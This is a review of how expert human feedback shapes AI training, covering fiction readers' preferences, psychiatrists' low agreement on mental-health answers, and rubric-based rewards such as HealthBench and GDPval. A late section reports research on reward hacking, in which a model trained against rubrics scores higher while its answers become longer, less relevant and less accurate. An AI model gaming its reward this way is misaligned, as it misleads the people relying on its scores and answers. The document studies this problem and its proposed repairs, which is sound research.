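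A direct test would be to give the same assignments to one model before and after its preference training and have trained readers compare the results. Researchers could then train one copy of the model on trained readers' labels and another on general readers' labels. Chakrabarty and colleagues have published judgements on only 240 pairs, which would be a very small start.

### Learning from writers' edits

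Professional writers' edits could be more informative per passage than their choices between passages. If a writer deletes a simile and changes nothing else, a developer can train a reward model with the edited version as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. Differences in subject or plot can't account for that preference, as they could if the two passages had different authors.

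In *Can AI Writing Be Salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Philippe Laban and Chien-Sheng Wu (2025) studied how edits could reduce the quirks of AI prose. Chakrabarty and Dhillon say the study found clichés, purple prose, poor sentence structure and unnecessary exposition. But a reward model trained on such edits would learn the editors' taste. Explanations that an editor cuts may appeal to some general readers by making a passage easier to follow.

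### Why earlier studies disagree

Research on AI writing has produced contradictory headlines. In a 2024 study of AI poems by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, ordinary readers often preferred AI-generated work to that of canonical authors, including Shakespeare. Literary experts in other studies overwhelmingly preferred human writing. Marco and colleagues looked for an explanation in five public datasets containing 1,471 stories and the judgements of 101 readers. They report how often readers favoured AI in four of them:

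| Human writers | AI models | Readers | AI favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average writers | A small fine-tuned model | Business students | 58% |
| Writing students | Twelve language models | Literature students | 23% |
| The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | Literary experts | 13% |
| Authors in *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | Professors, agents and writers | 2% |

The readers become more expert down the table, but the writing they judged changes too. Business students compared a small model with average writers, while the experts at the bottom compared larger models with stories from a leading magazine. These rates alone can't show how much of the fall from 58% to 2% comes from the readers. The main fiction study provides a better estimate because trained writers and general readers judged the same pairs. The two groups still differed by about 30 percentage points on the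 quality of prompted passages.

To compare the readers, Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, vocabulary, range of topics and changes in emotional tone. They trained a separate statistical model for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader had rated higher, then recorded which features the model relied on. The analysis had no information about the readers' expertise, but it separated them into one cluster of mostly lay readers and another of mostly experts. The lay cluster's choices depended more on readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, while the expert cluster's depended more on themes, rhythm, rhetorical variety and emotion. Literature students appeared in both clusters.

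Experts also tended to prefer stories in which neighbouring sentences were less closely related in meaning. A reader who wants a passage to flow might see these jumps in meaning as a fault, which would help explain how both groups can read attentively and still disagree about which story is better.

The clusters may partly reflect the stories, because the critics and the business students read different ones. A feature can only help predict a reader's choices if it varies among the stories that reader saw. If all the stories in one dataset had similar themes, its readers would seem not to care about themes. Having both groups read the same stories would remove this problem.

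### The case for general readers

Most people who read an AI system's writing have no literary training, and it is reasonable for them to want clear prose. General readers also leaned towards AI in a 2026 *New York Times* quiz cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. People who choose to take a newspaper quiz aren't a random sample, but they are a different group from Prolific's users.

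Trained readers' higher agreement doesn't prove that they are better judges, because they learned to write in similar programmes and may share a bias. OpenAI's screened contractors could likewise share the researchers' standards. Some of the trained readers raised this possibility in interviews for the companion study. One compared AI's uniform voice to the "homogenizing impulse" of American writing programmes, and another said that students arrive having read the same books. A third admitted looking mainly for readability when judging the passages.

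The general readers in the study may not represent people who buy fiction, though the researchers suggest they do. They were Prolific users who qualified by nationality, education and record of accepted work, not by interest in novels. Someone who regularly reads literary fiction but has no writing degree might agree with either group.

### The case for trained readers

A trained reader can sometimes point to a fault that other people then recognise. One of the three who judged the Tulathimutte passage asked how imagined reactions could unspool in Technicolor, since only film unspools. A general reader might have passed over the phrase but found the objection convincing afterwards. Researchers could test this by showing general readers the trained readers' comments, without revealing which passage the trained readers preferred overall, and asking them to choose again. If many switched, their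 first choices would have come more from missing faults than from a settled difference in taste.

Some faults also show up only after a lot of reading. Comparing one AI passage with one human passage can't reveal that the model uses the same kind of simile in every story. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite research showing that writers who rely on AI produce stories that are less varied as a group, even though each story may be good. Writing teachers and editors read many pieces by different people, so they may notice such repetition sooner. But a preference label for a single pair can't record it, even when an expert gives the label.

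The short passages limit both arguments. From 450 words, a reader can judge a sentence, an image or a voice, but not whether a plot holds together or a character changes convincingly. The prompted results also come from models that were about two years old by late 2026. Newer models may use fewer of the phrases that trained readers disliked, so applying the 27% and 57% figures to them would require a new comparison.

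## Three psychiatrists rating answers about mental health

The trained writers who judged fiction agreed with each other far more than general readers did. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists score the same 360 answers from language models. Although psychiatrists share a long medical training, diagnostic manuals and published guidelines, the three agreed so little that the researchers advise developers against simply averaging such scores.

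### Ninety prompts and eight scales

The researchers chose ten ways in which a bad answer could do harm, such as supporting suicidal thoughts, colluding with a delusion or punishing behaviour typical of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and wrote nine prompts for each. The nine prompts covered every combination of three levels of severity, based on established clinical scales, and three levels of directness. A man with a moderate drinking problem might hint that his after-work routine has become "more... elaborate", or say outright that he is drinking a ton more than he ever did.

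GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90 prompts. Before scoring the answers, the three psychiatrists had a 90-minute calibration session in which they went through the scales, scored practice answers and discussed where they differed. They then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, using a written description of every score. They didn't know which model had written an answer. This produced 1,080 annotations of eight scores each.

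### How far apart the scores were

| Factor | Rater A's average | Rater B's average | Rater C's average | ICC for one rater | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.067 |
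| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Practical next steps | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.209 |

Jafari and colleagues count an ICC below 0.40 as poor, and every factor's ICC was below that. The widest gap, 1.69 points between psychiatrists A and C, was on boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer explains a language model's limits and when to see a professional. Across all factors, A scored an answer higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. Careless scoring alone would have made those two shares about equal.

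The researchers also measured how far, on average, the three scores for an answer lay from their mean. Scores of 3, 4 and 4 give 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. Disagreement was lowest for ADHD, at 0.46, and reached 0.57 for self-harm and 0.60 for suicidal thoughts. Jafari and colleagues stress that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, and the six most disputed answers were all on those subjects. But in their table, disagreement was slightly higher for hallucinations than for either. The gap between suicide and ADHD is modest, at about 0.14 points, though probably not due to chance.

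### Safety, engagement and culture

The researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes after the scoring. Rater A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed those that did no active harm. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and said a safe answer could fail by being "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". Rater C looked for cultural context. Because a model lacks information about how isolated its users are or whom they might consult, C wanted it to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional.

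In an invented case, a woman writes that she has lain awake most nights and felt worthless since moving in with her husband's parents. A model replies that it is sorry, that these can be signs of depression, and that she should see a doctor this week and ring a crisis line if she ever feels unsafe.

A psychiatrist who puts safety first might give this a 5, because it does no harm and covers an emergency. One who wants to keep her talking might give it a 3, because it is kind but contains no questions for her and would suit almost anybody. One who looks for cultural context might give it a 1, because its advice relies on her being able to see a doctor without her in-laws' involvement and it has no notice that an AI wrote it.

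The average is 3, which matches one psychiatrist's rating but doesn't show that another thought the answer was ready to send and another thought it needed replacing. It also doesn't show that the psychiatrist who gave a 3 objected to the answer's generic tone.

Now suppose the model gives a second answer. It says that it is an AI, asks whether she can speak to anyone privately and suggests discreet ways to reach a doctor, but leaves out the crisis line.

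| | Safety first | Engagement | Cultural context | Average of all three | Average of the first two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Second answer | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3.7 | 3.0 |

The full panel prefers the second answer. If the developer had recruited only the other two psychiatrists, the first would have won, and a reward model trained on their averages would have learned to favour it. Jafari and colleagues therefore call averaging a policy choice rather than a neutral calculation. It can be a good policy. An answer that all three score 4 beats one with scores of 5, 3 and 1, which seems right if the developer wants an answer every clinician can accept. But someone should choose that policy deliberately, and most developers who average scores probably haven't.

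### Strict raters and opposed raters

Jafari and colleagues take the alpha of −0.203 on boundaries to mean that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low. Differences in strictness can also make alpha negative. If one rater gave every answer a 4, another a 3.5 and the third a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, even though no two raters ever put a pair of answers in opposite orders. The ICC on boundaries was slightly positive, which can happen only if the raters on balance put the answers in a similar order.

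Rater C gave a 2 on boundaries to 332 of the 360 answers. The researchers point out that C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that Rater A scored 4 (163 of 170). But C also gave a 2 to 89% of the other answers, so knowing A's score barely helps predict C's.

Most preference labels are comparisons, so differences in strictness don't affect them. A psychiatrist who finds every answer inadequate can still say which of two is better. A rough calculation from the published averages, ICC and alpha suggests that without the differences in strictness, the ICC on boundaries would be around 0.3. That is still poor, but it would mean that the psychiatrists partly agree rather than hold opposite standards.

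A narrow range of scores also lowers the ICC. Suppose disagreement between raters adds a variance of 0.5 to the scores. If real differences between answers add only 0.2, the ICC is 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29. If the same raters judge a mixture of excellent and terrible answers, and the real differences add 1.5, the ICC is 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75. All three psychiatrists gave average scores close to 4 or above on both harm factors, so there may have been few very dangerous answers for them to agree about.

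The meaning of those harm scores is also unclear. In their results, Jafari and colleagues treat a high score as more harm, and conclude that C found the answers the most harmful and the least helpful. But on the printed scale, 5 means "No foreseeable harm". If the psychiatrists followed that scale, C thought the answers were safer than the other two psychiatrists did, and B thought they were the most dangerous. The researchers also report overall averages that combine all eight factors, and these make sense only if 5 is always good. C would then have found the answers mostly harmless but inadequate.

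### Psychiatrists' agreement about patients

Clinicians also disagree when they diagnose patients. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) tested criteria for the fifth edition of the main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. Two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. Jafari and colleagues cite kappas from 0.20, for generalised anxiety, to 0.78, for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia, but three of the 23 diagnoses with usable results fell below 0.20.

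Some of these figures resemble the pattern in the AI ratings. Kappa was 0.61 for ADHD, 0.28 for major depression and −0.03 for non-suicidal self-injury. But the resemblance is suggestive at best, because the self-injury figure comes from one hospital where few patients had the diagnosis, and kappa was 0.77 at a second hospital, which had too few patients for a precise estimate.

Two clinicians may disagree about a patient because the patient told them different things. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, removed this source of disagreement by using written cases. They asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose up to two of nine cases each. Agreement (alpha) was 0.48 overall and 0.50 among fully qualified psychiatrists, and doctors with more years of experience did not agree significantly more. Doctors often mistook schizophrenia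 for obsessive-compulsive disorder, a personality disorder or bipolar disorder, but 94% recognised the case of bipolar disorder.

Boberg and colleagues add that psychiatry has relaxed its standard for good agreement. In the 1970s researchers called only a kappa above 0.7 satisfactory, while those running the trials for the 2013 manual called 0.40 to 0.59 "good". The three psychiatrists' agreement was poor by either standard. But the nine written cases covered very different conditions, which makes a high alpha easier to reach than with 360 mostly acceptable answers.

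Studies of diagnosis also suggest that measurement can help. In *DSM-5 Field Trials*, clinicians interviewed in their usual way. *Navigating young minds* tested the Greek version of a structured interview for children and adolescents, in which clinicians follow set questions. Its kappa for major depression was 0.84, three times the 0.28 in *DSM-5 Field Trials*. The Greek sample was small, and the studies differ in more than the interview, so we can't attribute the whole difference to structure.

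### Studies with more clinicians

A much larger study of AI answers, *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), found high agreement among its raters, unlike the study with three psychiatrists. It recruited 100 mental health practitioners, most of them counsellors or therapists, and took 100 real questions from a public forum. Each question had one answer from a therapist and three from language models. For each question, five practitioners scored all four answers side by side, without being told that any came from a model. Alpha, averaged over the questions, ranged from 0.72 for toxicity to 0.83 for empathy. The psychiatrists' alpha for empathy was slightly negative.

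Alpha was higher partly because the answers were easier to tell apart, with average overall scores ranging from 2.60 for the forum's therapists to 4.29 for Llama 3.3. Seeing four answers together may also have led practitioners to spread their scores in similar ways, while each psychiatrist had to remember what a 3 meant from one answer to the next. The larger panel doesn't explain the difference, because adding raters doesn't by itself raise alpha.

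Li and colleagues reported no alpha for whether an answer gave advice that only a licensed professional should give, which was the question most closely related to boundaries. Some experts in the pilot studies had been uncertain about this question, so the researchers added an "I am not sure" option. Raters could therefore agree closely about empathy and still disagree about what an AI system should be allowed to do.

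OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers in serious mental health situations and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. OpenAI calls this agreement fair, but doesn't say what share of answers the experts found desirable. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if that share was half, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if it was 80%.

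*Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reviews how reliably clinicians assess whether a defendant's mental state removes responsibility for a crime. It reports lower agreement among practising clinicians than among trained raters who follow strict research procedures. This again suggests that procedure affects agreement, though these clinicians assess a person, not a model's answer.

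### Would better measurement settle the matter?

Jafari and colleagues think more discussion among the psychiatrists could only suppress the coherent philosophies that the interviews revealed. They say the psychiatrists had already calibrated their scoring. Rater B said "there's no blood test for a good response," and Jafari and colleagues also doubt that there is a correct answer to find.

The boundaries scale is a poor test of this claim because its wording makes the split likely. A score of 2 means "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a score of 4 means "Clear role statement; recommends professional care when warranted". Many answers probably met half of each description, recommending a doctor without mentioning that the advice came from an AI. C, who required an explicit reminder, could reasonably give such an answer a 2, while A, who accepted a referral as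 long as the answer didn't claim to be therapy, could reasonably give it a 4. Their average of 3 means a partial disclaimer and slightly bossy advice, which doesn't describe the answer they rated.

Asking the psychiatrists three yes-or-no questions about each answer would avoid this: whether it includes a disclaimer that it comes from an AI, whether it recommends professional help, and whether it attempts a diagnosis. They would probably agree on most of these. They might still disagree about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but a developer could then see that this was what they disagreed about.

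Other disagreements may come from missing facts. Raters who see an answer in isolation don't know the patient's age, history or family, and B remarked that each rater had to imagine who was receiving it. A teenager with no one to talk to and an adult who already sees a therapist may need different replies. If agreement rose when the researchers added such details to the prompts, that would show that some disagreements that look philosophical arose because the raters imagined different patients.

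Some of the psychiatrists' beliefs are also predictions that evidence could correct. B thinks cold answers drive people away, and A worries that reassurance may feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. A study could follow users and measure how often either happens. Refining the rating scale can't supply that information, so the researchers are right that further calibration has limits. But evidence about outcomes would narrow the disagreement to a smaller dispute over values, such as whether an AI system should remind people that it is an AI even if the reminder puts some of them off.

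The study can't measure how large that remaining dispute is. Each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so nobody knows how often they would have repeated their own scores. The interviews took place after the scoring, so a psychiatrist could describe something as a principle when it had partly been a habit. Scores for severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, which suggests that the raters formed one general impression of danger, much as Hosking and colleagues suspected of crowd raters. For B, scores for empathy and boundaries also correlated, at 0.90.

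Three raters also can't show how common each outlook is. Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so its effect on the ratings can't be separated from that of the individual. All three also trained in the United States. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge the small panel and present their result as proof that such disagreement can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does.

A bigger panel would make the average more repeatable. If one rater's ICC is r, the average of k similar raters has an ICC of

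k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For average scores to reach a reliability of 0.75, which Jafari and colleagues count as excellent, a developer would need eight psychiatrists to rate active listening and 32 to rate boundaries. Another panel of 32 would then produce much the same averages, but those averages would still combine scores from psychiatrists who require a disclaimer with scores from psychiatrists who don't.

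Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their outlook before they start rating, and that developers keep the scores separate by outlook. For a service with a known purpose, such as a crisis line, the developer could then give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits it. A general chatbot has no such purpose, and the researchers suggest more cautious behaviour or human review where experts disagree most. Declaring outlooks in advance would also test whether philosophy divides the raters, as the researchers propose. If it does, a large panel's declared outlooks should predict its scores.

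## Professionals who write the marking criteria: HealthBench and GDPval

A rubric replaces a single score, such as a psychiatrist's 2 out of 5, with separate yes-or-no questions that each carry points. AI developers now hire lawyers, doctors, bankers and other professionals to write rubrics, usually with a task and an ideal answer. A language model then marks new answers against the rubrics, so the professionals' judgement affects training even though they never read most of the answers.

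### Why developers pay for criteria

Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for *You Could Be Next* (2026), a report in The Verge and New York Magazine. He describes an industry fear that progress would stall, because chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs, but there is no comparable test of whether a financial analysis is good. Developers therefore set out to create such tests, and have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write down what counts as good work in their field.

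Reusing expert-written criteria is cheaper than asking experts to judge every answer. In GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional work, an expert took 109 minutes on average to review one piece of work, and OpenAI values that time at $86. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run on requests with about seven expert-curated criteria each, in which a language model did all the marking for about $12. Based on the run's settings, the model marked about 12,800 answers, at roughly a tenth of a cent each.

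One of Dzieza's interviewees, whom he calls Katya, joined a project at the data company Mercor in which hundreds of people wrote requests a user might make, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Some clients want rubrics only for tasks that models still fail, so the worker must first find such a task. In larger projects, teams of professionals spend days role-playing an invented company. One team played a mining firm deciding whether to build data centres, and produced emails, meeting notes and forecasts for others to build tasks from.

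The pressures on raters described earlier affect this work too. One retail expert, whose time limit per task fell from eight hours to three and a half, secretly asked chatbots how to make her requests harder. Data companies forbid this because their customers are paying for human knowledge.

### The size of the trade

*Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among Mercor's customers. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in November 2026 that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of October 2025. He also claims that its network has more than five million experts. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026), reprinted from The New York Times, reports that only 30,000 contractors work at any one time and that, by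 the company's account, they together earn more than $4 million a day.

Foody put Mercor's annualized revenue at $2 billion in July 2026, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, but contractors reportedly receive 60–70% of what customers pay. That would leave Mercor with $600–800 million and contractors with $1.2–1.4 billion, which is close to what $4 million a day adds up to over a year. The figures are roughly consistent, though most come from the company.

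Competitors make similar claims about their workers. Scale AI, valued at more than $29 billion in 2025 after an investment from Meta, says it has over 700,000 workers with degrees. Surge AI advertises Supreme Court litigators and musicians with platinum records, and its criticism of public votes also helps to sell this service. These companies also sell ratings, voice recordings and other data, so their totals overstate the market for rubrics.

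### How a rubric becomes a reward

In the simplest version, a language model reads an answer and decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. The reward is the share of the points earned:

reward = points for the criteria met / total points available

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this the standard choice and attributes the name "explicit aggregation" to *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early paper on the method. A rubric can also contain penalties, which take points away when an answer does something it shouldn't.

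Suppose a client asks a law firm whether it can sue a supplier that delivered parts three months late, and attaches the contract and some emails. A lawyer writes five criteria for marking the reply. Memo A sets out the law fully and recommends suing. Memo B cites emails showing that no other company makes the part and that the client needs another shipment by spring. It recommends using the claim to negotiate a discount and guaranteed delivery dates, but discusses only one of the two leading cases.

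| Criterion | Points | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the clause that caps damages | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Calculates the deadline for suing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Discusses both leading cases | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Estimates what the client could recover | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Separates facts, analysis and conclusion | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 17 |

A senior partner would probably send memo B, because the client could lose its only source of parts by winning the lawsuit. But A gets a reward of 1.00 and B only 0.85, since no criterion mentions the supply of parts. A common training algorithm has the model write several answers to a request and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. With only these two memos, the average is 0.925, so training would push the model towards A and away from B. If the partner had just chosen between the two memos, the label would have favoured the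 better one, though it wouldn't have included a reason.

Adding up points creates another problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that an answer can miss a critical criterion and make up the lost points on easier ones. A memo that overlooks the cap on damages but meets every other criterion earns 15 points. One that finds the cap, the deadline and the likely damages, but has no headings and cites no cases, earns 14. The first memo scores higher even though it could lead the client to expect money it can never recover.

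One remedy is to group criteria that must all hold. If a memo earns the 10 points for the cap and the estimate only when it gets both right, the memo that missed the cap falls to 10 points and the other keeps its 14. Memo B still gets no credit for its best feature, which isn't on the list.

Developers can also use a program to check exact details, such as a date or a number, and a language model to judge the other criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) does this, but several leading models draft its criteria and another step merges them, so a "rubric reward" doesn't necessarily reflect any professional's judgement.

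### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test how language models handle health questions. According to the news site TechRound, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries and assembled 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages. The doctors wrote a separate checklist for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in all, or nearly ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty, and a grader based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks which ones an answer meets.

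The Decoder reports that in tests with models from September 2024, doctors could improve the models' answers by editing them, while doctors who wrote answers without help scored lowest. By April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than the doctors. The checklists may partly explain this, because about three-quarters of the points reward an answer for including something. A doctor who writes four careful sentences would score lower than a model that covers every item at length. GPT-4.1 also marked its own answers, which may have raised its score.

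OpenAI checked the grader against doctors on 34 criteria that it applied to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed these data, which contain 60,896 judgements by 186 of the doctors. Two or more doctors judged whether each answer met a given criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Pairs of doctors gave the same verdict about 78% of the time. But because doctors judged the criterion met 77% of the time, they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, which makes kappa about 0.38.

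The main measure of the grader was macro F1. It averages how well the grader matches doctors on "met" verdicts and on "not met" verdicts, so a grader that ticks everything does badly. Ticking at random scores about 0.5 and a perfect match scores 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and the disagreement rate implies a score of about 0.69 for one doctor against another. (Borgohain and Mariathas give 55% to 75% as the range of agreement, both among doctors and between doctors and the model. Those percentages are probably macro F1 too, since doctors gave the same verdict more often than that.)

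On these criteria, then, GPT-4.1 could replace a doctor as a grader about as well as another doctor could. It is usable, but a doctor would fairly often disagree with its judgement on a single criterion. Averaging over thousands of criteria helps only if the disputed judgements don't all favour the same kind of answer.

The doctors differed little in strictness, with differences between markers accounting for only 2.4% of the variation in ticks. In the other study, one of the three psychiatrists gave almost every answer a 2 on boundaries. A specific yes-or-no question probably leaves markers less room to apply their own scale than a score from 1 to 5 does, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

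Borgohain and Mariathas also found that when a conversation left out relevant facts or was ambiguously worded, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high as for conversations without uncertainty. Uncertainty in medicine itself made no difference. These results fit the suspicion that some of the psychiatrists' disagreement came from imagining different patients. However, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and neither the doctors' specialties nor the wording of the criteria explained much of the rest.

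### GDPval

*GDPval*, which OpenAI published later in 2025, tests models on professional work such as spreadsheets, slides and design files. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) selected 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. They accepted fewer than one in ten of the professionals who applied, and those they chose had 14 years of experience on average. These experts turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, usually some reference files, and a finished piece of work. A task would take a professional about seven hours on average.

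For 220 of the tasks, OpenAI had other experts in the same occupation compare a model's work with the human expert's. They read the request and the files, ranked the unlabelled pieces of work and explained their choices in detail. Each comparison took more than an hour. These rankings are still preference labels, but they come from people who know the job and have time to check the work. The experts could reward a memo like B even if no one had listed its strengths in advance.

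Pairs of experts agreed 70.8% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. That is close to the figures for OpenAI's contractors in 2022, but these tasks are so much harder that the comparison is little evidence of which group judged better.

The comparison wasn't perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Experts who disliked AI-written work could therefore have marked it down.

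The best of the first seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, beat or tied with the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. The win rate of OpenAI's own models rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. Claude stood out for formatting and layout, and GPT-5 for following instructions and calculating correctly. Prompting GPT-5 to check its files for formatting errors and other mistakes raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Experts, like Arena voters, respond to appearance, but in these tasks appearance is part of the job, because a client won't accept a slide with half the text cut off.

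A win rate also counts every loss the same, however badly the model did. Other experts reviewed the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. They judged its work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of their ratings, including about 3% where they judged it catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. In 23% of the ratings, they thought GPT-5 had done better than the human.

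OpenAI also built an automatic grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, about five points less than the experts agreed with each other, and it agreed less often when judging strong OpenAI models. OpenAI recommends it only as a cheaper substitute for expert grading.

Researchers using GDPval in 2026 went further in replacing the experts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the task's rubric and has it choose between the AI system's work and the human expert's. The result is still a share of wins and ties. In a consistency check, that model and two others agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of choices. This agreement doesn't show that they're better judges than the human experts, since they may share the same bias. Because a model has replaced the experts as judge, the results also can't be compared directly with the 47.6% from 2025.

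### Meeting the criteria and giving worse answers

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a model trains against a rubric for a long time. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells expert data. They trained a fairly small model (7 billion parameters) on medical and scientific questions.

Some of the gains came from marking errors. The researchers had three leading models check every criterion for which the trained model had just begun to earn credit. With a weak marker, GPT-4o-mini, the share of this new credit that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With a stronger marker, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both markers wrongly gave credit when an answer met only some parts of a criterion, merely implied a point, or made a related point instead of the exact one. Such a marker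 might have ticked "discusses both leading cases" for memo B.

Better marking can't make up for criteria that leave something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three leading models compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger marker with those from the original model. The judges chose the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the criteria, but chose the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The verdict must therefore have reversed on at least 64% of the questions.

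The judges without criteria also scored five qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the make-up of the rubrics caused this. In the ones they examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or avoiding something unwanted. The share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell slightly in the second. Its answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

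These percentages are indirect evidence, because language models made all the comparisons and doctors might have judged the longer answers differently. The training criteria were also generated automatically, so the experiment didn't show that professionals' rubrics fail in the same way. But on HealthBench, whose criteria doctors wrote, criteria for including things still carried 76.1% of the weight, against 22.5% for the rest, and the researchers found a similar pattern there. The model trained with the stronger marker also kept improving on HealthBench until the end, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the decline.

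The study also didn't train a second model on preference labels, so it can't show which reward produces better answers. Preference training has a similar problem, as Wen and colleagues found when approval rose but correctness barely changed. *Autorubric*'s small training run showed a similar pattern to Mahmoud and colleagues' results. Style, phrasing and format improved most, and the model still failed some criteria about content and facts.

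Researchers have proposed several repairs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model can't keep tailoring its answers to the same list. It measures how far the training marker overrates the model by having a stronger model from another company mark the same answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to find and fix faults in the rubric before training begins. Both rely on language models to recognise better answers, so an error those models share could go uncorrected.

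### Can professionals list good judgement in advance?

Fortune (2026) describes Mercor as challenging the assumption that human judgement is off limits to AI. The first argument for that challenge is that people can read a rubric. If the partner at the law firm saw the five criteria, she could object that they ignore the client's need for parts, and the lawyer could add a sixth. A reward model trained on thousands of choices has no written criteria for her to object to. Separate criteria also show where two experts disagree, which the psychiatrists' scores didn't.

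A list also suits work in which most failures are omissions. Forgetting to ask about pregnancy before recommending a drug is a mistake that any doctor could list in advance. Checking for it every time is probably more useful than asking a tired rater which answer seems better.

The opposing view is that the most important part of professional judgement shows only in particular cases. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called knowledge "tacit" when people can use it but can't fully put it into words. Memo B is a milder example, because any lawyer who reads it can explain why it is better, but it is hard to think of that reason before the memo exists. Katya and her colleagues wrote their criteria after writing an ideal answer, so these described the strengths of that answer. If the lawyer had written memo A as the ideal answer, memo B's advice would have earned no points.

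Adding the missing criterion only partly helps. Suppose the lawyer gives five points to any memo that "considers the client's relationship with the supplier". B now earns 22 points out of 25 and A earns 20. But if a model adds one stock sentence to A, advising the client to bear the relationship in mind while suing, A earns all 25. A memo can meet the criterion just by mentioning the relationship, whereas B's insight was that the relationship should change the advice.

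Faults are even harder to list than strengths. Mahmoud and colleagues note that a rubric can list the facts an answer should contain, but not all the ways it could mislead. The trained reader who asked how imagined reactions could "unspool" in Technicolor noticed a fault nobody would have listed. Dzieza found a job advertisement for experts in the humour of young North American teenagers, which required them to explain jokes in clear, logical language. A person could do that well and still write a rubric that gives full marks to jokes teenagers wouldn't find funny.

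A rubric can leave room for such judgement by including a broad criterion, such as "a senior partner would send this memo without changes". Many criteria already work partly like this. When three language models sorted HealthBench's shared criteria, they classed about 70% as calling for a value judgement rather than a check of facts or procedure, though they agreed only moderately on which ones. The broader a criterion is, the closer it is to a preference, and in training that preference is a language model's rather than the professional's.

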